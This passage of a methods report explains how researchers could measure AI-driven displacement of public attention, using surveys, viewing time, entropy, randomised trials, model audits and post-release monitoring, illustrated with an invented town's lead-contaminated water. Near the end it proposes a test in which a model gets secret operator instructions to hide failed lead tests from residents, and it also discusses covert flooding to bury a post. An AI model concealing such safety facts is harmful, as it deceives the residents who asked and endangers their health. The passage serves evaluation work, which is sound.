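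Any list that includes lead also reminds people about lead. Unaided recall avoids this by asking people, without prompts, to write down what they remember from a feed or a conversation. It shows whether the issue registered, but not whether they thought it mattered, since people also remember things because they were odd or funny. Someone then has to sort the answers. In the Dutch survey, two students coded 3,965 answers by topic and by event, so "Ajax" counted as sport under topic and as an Ajax football game under event. A careful questionnaire would begin with recall, then ask an open question about important problems, and leave any list until last. Open questions are practical on a large scale. WashU's *Americans' Top Concerns Reflect Both Common Ground and Partisan Splits* reports that 10,492 people have answered one since 2023.

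### Viewing time and coverage

Viewing time is a more direct measure of attention. Lin, Pennycook and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying attention via dwell time and engagement*, showed Americans an imitation social media feed of 120 posts and recorded how long each post was on screen. When two posts were fully visible, the researchers had to assume that the person was looking at both. They excluded viewing times of more than 30 seconds. They also subtracted an estimate of the time each person took to click "like" or "share", because that time would otherwise be counted as attention to the post.

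Participants spent longer on sensational posts but were more likely to like or share credible ones. A researcher who counted only likes and shares would therefore misjudge which posts took up people's time. *Information diets are more diverse in attention than in engagement* reports a similar gap. In its experiment, people's ideology was about seven times as strongly associated with what they engaged with as with what they paid attention to. Engagement data would not show that a hundred residents had read a post about lead if none of them clicked anything.

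An evaluator can calculate *D* in seconds by comparing how long two groups viewed posts about lead. The result doesn't show what they thought about while they looked. An assistant's answers would need a different measure, because a subject that an answer omits has no viewing time to record.

Share of coverage is easier to measure, since a researcher only has to sort articles, posts or answers by subject and count them. But it shows only what was available, not how much attention people gave it. On Deezer, AI-generated tracks made up about half of uploads but at most 3% of streams, so a count of uploads would have greatly overstated how much listening they displaced.

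### Entropy

Instead of following one issue, researchers can ask how evenly a whole agenda spreads its attention. According to Lewallen (2026), in *Big & rich*, Shannon entropy has become the most common measure of this in policy research. If *p*ᵢ is the share of attention that issue *i* receives, the entropy is

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ.

Shannon entropy is zero when one issue gets all the attention and highest when all issues get equal shares. With four issues, the maximum is 2 bits. *The Importance of Attention Diversity and How to Measure It* (Boydstun, Bevan and Thomas, 2014) recommends entropy over the Herfindahl index, a rival measure from economics, because entropy responds better to changes in agendas that are already very concentrated or very diverse. The paper uses natural logarithms, which makes every value about 31% lower than in bits but doesn't affect comparisons.

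Suppose four issues in a town have shares of 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10. The entropy is

0.529 + 0.521 + 0.464 + 0.332 ≈ 1.85 bits.

If the shares change to 0.55, 0.25, 0.12 and 0.08, it falls to

0.474 + 0.500 + 0.367 + 0.292 ≈ 1.63 bits.

The agenda has narrowed, but entropy doesn't say which issue lost. The table gives two versions of the second month.

| Issue | First month | Second month, version 1 | Second month, version 2 |
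|---|---|---|---|
| Stadium | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.08 |
| Traffic | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Schools | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Lead | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.55 |
| Entropy | 1.85 bits | 1.63 bits | 1.63 bits |

In version 1 the stadium has crowded out every other issue, while in version 2 the town has discovered that its water is poisoned. Boydstun and colleagues show the same property by swapping the shares of two issues, which leaves all four diversity measures they test unchanged.

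Entropy also doesn't reflect the total amount of attention. If residents read 100 posts in the first month and 200 in the second, the number about lead rises from 10 to 16 under version 1, so lead gets more attention even though the agenda is narrower. Entropy is also least sensitive to small issues. When an issue with 1% of the attention disappears and the others divide its share in proportion, entropy falls by less than a tenth of a bit. The nurse's letter was one of about 60 in an ordinary month, so losing it would barely have changed the entropy.

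Peter and colleagues found that brainstorming raised their models' overall diversity score but left some climate solutions almost absent. A falling score is a reason to look at individual issues, but some can be neglected even when the score rises.

### A randomised test

The most direct design randomly assigns people to use a feed, or an assistant, either with or without the competing content. *Yourfeed* (Epstein and Lin, 2022) describes a tool that could run the feed version. Researchers choose which posts each group sees, the tool records viewing time, and participants then take a survey. In one suggested experiment, researchers vary the number of posts about climate change and then ask people how important they consider the issue. To test displacement, researchers would instead keep the climate posts constant, add posts about something else, and ask the same question.

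In a hypothetical trial, researchers give 2,000 adults ten minutes each with a feed about an invented town. The control group's feed has 120 posts, ten of them about lead in the water. The treatment group's feed has the same posts plus 120 AI-written ones about a stadium, with all 240 in random order. Participants can skip posts, stop to watch a video or leave early. They then write down what they remember, name up to three important problems facing the town, and rate their support for replacing the pipes from 0 to 100.

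With 1,000 people in each group, 20% of the control group and 15% of the treatment group name lead. Average support for replacing the pipes is 70 in both. The fall in the share naming lead, with its 95% interval, is

5 ± 1.96 × √(20 × 80/1,000 + 15 × 85/1,000) ≈ 5 ± 3.3 percentage points,

or from about 1.7 to 8.3 points. If individual ratings of support have a standard deviation of 25, the interval for the difference in support is about 2.2 points either side of zero. The added posts have made people less likely to think of lead without detectably changing what they want done about it. An evaluation that measured only support, as current persuasion tests mostly do, would report no effect.

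Off and Trastulli give another reason to ask about importance and stance separately. In their surveys of six European countries, the characteristics that predicted how much priority people gave an issue often differed from those that predicted their opinion on it, so neither answer can replace the other.

Letting people name three problems makes the result more convincing, because they can add the stadium without dropping lead. Viewing time would help explain the result. If the treatment group spent half as long as the control group on the posts about lead, the added posts probably took up the rest of that time. If the treatment group spent just as long and still didn't name lead, the stadium may only have seemed more pressing.

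Smaller effects need much larger trials. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from *p*₁ to *p*₂ at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

people. For a fall from 20% to 15%, that is about 900. For a two-point fall, from 20% to 18%, it is about 6,000, or 12,000 for the whole trial. Google DeepMind's manipulation study was nearly that large, and the two experiments by Chen and colleagues were larger still when combined, so a trial of this size is realistic.

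### Comparison with existing tools

The hypothetical trial measures the effect of 120 extra posts but doesn't isolate AI's contribution, since a public relations firm could have written the posts too. A third group should therefore see as many stadium posts as people could produce with existing tools on the same budget. Suppose that is 60 posts, and 17% of this group name lead. AI then accounts for only two of the five points. With 1,000 people per group, the interval for those two points runs from about −1.2 to 5.2, so the trial could not show that AI had made displacement worse, even though it clearly detected displacement. Reliably detecting a two-point difference would take about 5,300 people per group.

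For an assistant, the existing tool is usually a search engine or a news site. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) offers a model for the control. Its 2,004 participants saw mock search pages, most of which had an AI summary at the top or in the middle, while the control group saw the same results without one. The researchers measured attitudes, intentions and support for policies, but they could also have asked which issues mattered. A test for displacement should use a broad search, such as one about a town's problems, because someone who searches for a named issue has already thought of it.

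Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, show that a test can detect a change in users' priorities even when the model is instructed not to recommend a decision or advocate any values. They asked 200 American adults to write advice for people facing real dilemmas. Some first spent up to ten minutes discussing the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini under those instructions, while the others read a fixed text of AI-written considerations. Participants who had the conversations placed personal interests higher relative to their obligations to others than the readers did, by 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations. The study concerns personal values, and results may differ for public issues. Using readers as the control group helps isolate the effect of conversation, but it can't show how either group compares with people who used no AI.

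### Attention that isn't scarce

Laboratory tests can easily remove the scarcity of attention they are meant to study. In an AI persuasion experiment described in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025), participants had to stay on the page with a video or chatbot for at least 30 seconds. This requirement makes sense for testing whether an argument persuades people who have heard it, but it makes displacement almost impossible to observe because people mainly miss an issue by scrolling past it.

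Showing posts one at a time has a similar effect. Epstein and Lin report that participants shared 7.7% of posts in a scrolling feed, compared with 32.5% in an earlier survey that showed posts individually. The studies differed in other ways too, but the gap is large enough to make single-post surveys a poor guide to how people behave in a feed. In the scrolling feed, people also spent the most time on the first post and the least on the last, so moving an issue down the page can reduce the attention it gets even if nobody removes it.

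Paid participants scrolling a test feed may read more carefully than someone waiting for a bus, and they don't have messages from friends to distract them. Researchers can get closer to ordinary use by altering the feeds people already have. *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (2024), a guide to such experiments, explains how a browser extension can reorder or remove posts on a real platform while recording time spent, clicks and shares. An evaluator could move AI-generated posts lower for half the volunteers and see whether that half spent longer on other subjects.

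Even an experiment with the extension can't show what would happen if a million new posts entered the platform, because the extension only rearranges what the platform has already selected for one person. The new posts would change that selection, and the company might also change its ranking system in response. A test of the model alone is even less informative, since it can measure how many different posts the model writes for a dollar but not where a platform would rank them.

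### People who share a feed

The interval in the hypothetical trial assumes that one participant's treatment doesn't affect another's answer. That is reasonable when everyone has a private feed, but on a real platform people change what others see. If the treatment group likes and shares the stadium posts, some will reach the control group. Suppose this lowers the share of controls who name lead from 20% to 18%. The measured fall then shrinks from five points to three, which understates the displacement because the control group was also affected.

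The remedy is to randomise whole groups that have little contact with one another. Epstein and Lin suggest dividing participants into separate "worlds", in which the order of the feed depends only on what people in the same world have done. Researchers could do something similar with towns or workplaces.

This costs statistical precision, because people in the same group tend to resemble one another. With *m* people in each group, the required sample grows by a factor of

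1 + (*m* − 1)*k*,

where *k* measures the resemblance, from 0 for none to 1 for identical answers. With 50 people per group and a *k* of only 0.02, the factor is 1.98. The interval for the five-point fall widens to roughly 0.3 to 9.7, and detecting a two-point fall takes about 12,000 people on each side, in 240 separate groups. A developer with a hundred million users could arrange that. Most universities would struggle.

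### Effects that fade

Rahman and colleagues gave their participants another dilemma a little later, this time without AI, and the shift in priorities had almost disappeared. In King, Schneer and White's news experiments, the extra discussion had ended by the sixth day. An evaluator who measured issue importance only right after people closed the feed could therefore report a large effect that disappears within days.

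Even a brief displacement of attention can do harm if people make a decision while it lasts. A follow-up measurement is therefore most useful on the day people would act, such as the day of a vote or the last day for comments on a plan. If no decision is near, a measurement after a week or a month is more informative than an immediate one.

The first survey can distort the follow-up because it asks everyone whether the town should replace its lead pipes. Both groups then know that lead is an issue, which alone may eliminate the difference between them. Researchers can avoid this by dividing each group at the start and surveying one part immediately and the other later. Nobody answers twice, but the trial needs twice as many people.

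### An audit of what models raise

A second design needs no human participants. Evaluators ask a model broad questions many times and count how often it raises each issue. Existing audits come close to this. *IssueBench* (2025) combines thousands of templates for realistic writing requests with hundreds of political issues and measures the stance a model takes. Its prompts name the issue, so it can't show which issues a model would have left out. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (2026) generates everyday conversations with simulated users who respond in different ways, then identifies the persuasive techniques models use without being asked. An audit of displacement could use the same kind of conversations and record the subjects models raise instead of their persuasive techniques.

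For example, an evaluator could write 20 short documents, each about a different problem in an invented town, and give them all to the assistant as search results. Simulated residents would then ask what the council should deal with first, what a new neighbour ought to know, or what to write to a councillor about. If last year's model mentions lead contamination in 60% of its answers and this year's in 30%, differences in search results can't explain the drop, because both models had the same documents. This also addresses a limitation that Peter and colleagues acknowledge in their study, which tested models without search results or any information about the user.

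Measuring how often a model mentions a rare subject requires many answers. If a model mentions lead 2% of the time, there is a 36% chance (0.98⁵⁰) that none of 50 independent answers will mention it, and an evaluator could wrongly conclude that the model never does. Sorting the answers by topic adds error. In a manual check, the system that Peter and colleagues used to assign terms to topics was right 89% of the time. That accuracy is enough to detect a fall in mentions from 60% to 30%, but errors at that rate could easily obscure a fall from 5% to 3%.

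Like Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan's work on arguments, an audit measures only what the model writes, and its result depends on what the evaluator compares the answers with. For routine testing, comparing successive versions of the model is the easiest choice to defend because nobody has to decide how often a model should mention lead, but it can't reveal an omission that every version shares.

### Monitoring after release

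Some effects appear only when many people use a system, so the third design tracks these effects over time. A developer could record which subjects come up in conversations with its assistant and how often the assistant introduces them. The researchers who ran the eight-week chatbot experiment recorded conversation subjects on their own service. Surveys could track the public agenda over the same period.

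Time series are easy to misread. In Wlezien's analysis of Gallup polls from 1945 to 2000, Americans named economic problems less often when they named foreign ones more often, which looks like competition for attention. But when Wlezien split the record in half, the pattern held only up to 1972. Mentions of the economy also rose when economic conditions worsened. Anyone monitoring public attention has to allow for such changes before blaming an AI system for a drop in attention to an issue.

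Researchers looking for displacement should also use the percentage of people who give an answer, as Wlezien does, rather than that answer's share of all answers. Suppose 20 of 100 people name lead, and the group gives 100 answers in total. If the same 20 people name lead the next year, but more people give a second answer and the total rises to 125, lead's share of the answers falls from 20% to 16% although nobody has stopped naming it.

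Natural experiments give better evidence than trends alone. Eisensee and Strömberg used the Olympic Games and news pressure to separate the effect of coverage from the severity of a disaster. Updates to an AI system could be used in a similar way if they reach some regions before others. Suppose the share of people naming lead falls from 12% to 9% in a region that has the update and from 12% to 11% in one that doesn't. The estimated effect is (12 − 9) − (12 − 11) = 2 points, if the two regions would otherwise have changed by the same amount. A developer could make that assumption safer by choosing the early regions at random.

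Outsiders can rarely measure attention displacement themselves. Epstein and Lin point out that social media companies run sophisticated experiments on their own users and mostly keep the results secret, while the data they give academics is often too aggregated to be very useful. AI developers hold the conversation records and decide when to release updates, so independent monitoring would depend on their cooperation or a law requiring it.

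### Thresholds and monitoring

Crossing a threshold obliges a company to act, so the test behind it must give results that depend mainly on the model and are similar when the test is repeated. There must also be a defensible reason to treat a particular score as too high. Few measures of attention displacement meet all three conditions today.

Hidden omission is the best candidate for measurement. An evaluator could give a model secret operator instructions to conceal that a town's water had failed its lead tests, then have simulated residents ask whether the water is safe to drink. The evaluator can judge the answers without ranking public issues, because the residents have asked and the town has a duty to tell them. If the model conceals the failure in none of 300 independent trials, the evaluator can be about 95% confident that the true rate of concealment is below 1% under those conditions.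 Concealment is harder to identify when residents ask about local problems in general, because leaving out lead could be an innocent choice. In that case, the evaluator would have to compare the model's answers with and without the secret instruction.

A threshold for covert flooding is possible, but it would be based on the model's capability. One team could try to bury a post on a simulated platform with the model's help while another team tried with existing tools, and the evaluator could count how many test readers still found the post in each case. Comparing the counts would show how much the model helps, which is what misuse evaluations normally measure. The result would also depend on how the simulated platform ranks posts, so a model that stayed below the threshold might still help bury posts on a real platform.

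The randomised test can't support a threshold yet. It can show that an assistant or a flood of posts makes fewer people think of lead, but nobody knows whether a drop of five points, or even 20, would change a council's vote. Good Authority, a political science site, notes that some researchers doubt that the importance people give an issue in a survey predicts even their own votes. Until someone shows how such a drop affects political decisions, a large effect is a reason to examine the model more closely, and perhaps to run a longer trial that measures petitions signed or meetings attended.

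Entropy, shares of coverage and trends in the public agenda are suitable only for monitoring, because too many things besides AI can change them. Unplanned overload is also suitable only for monitoring, because it depends on the size of the office that receives the letters. Losses are easier to count in an overloaded office than in a feed. The clerk could record how many days each letter waited and how many urgent letters he reached before the decisions they concerned. A developer can't see those figures, so the town would have to publish them, as curl's maintainers did with their reports.
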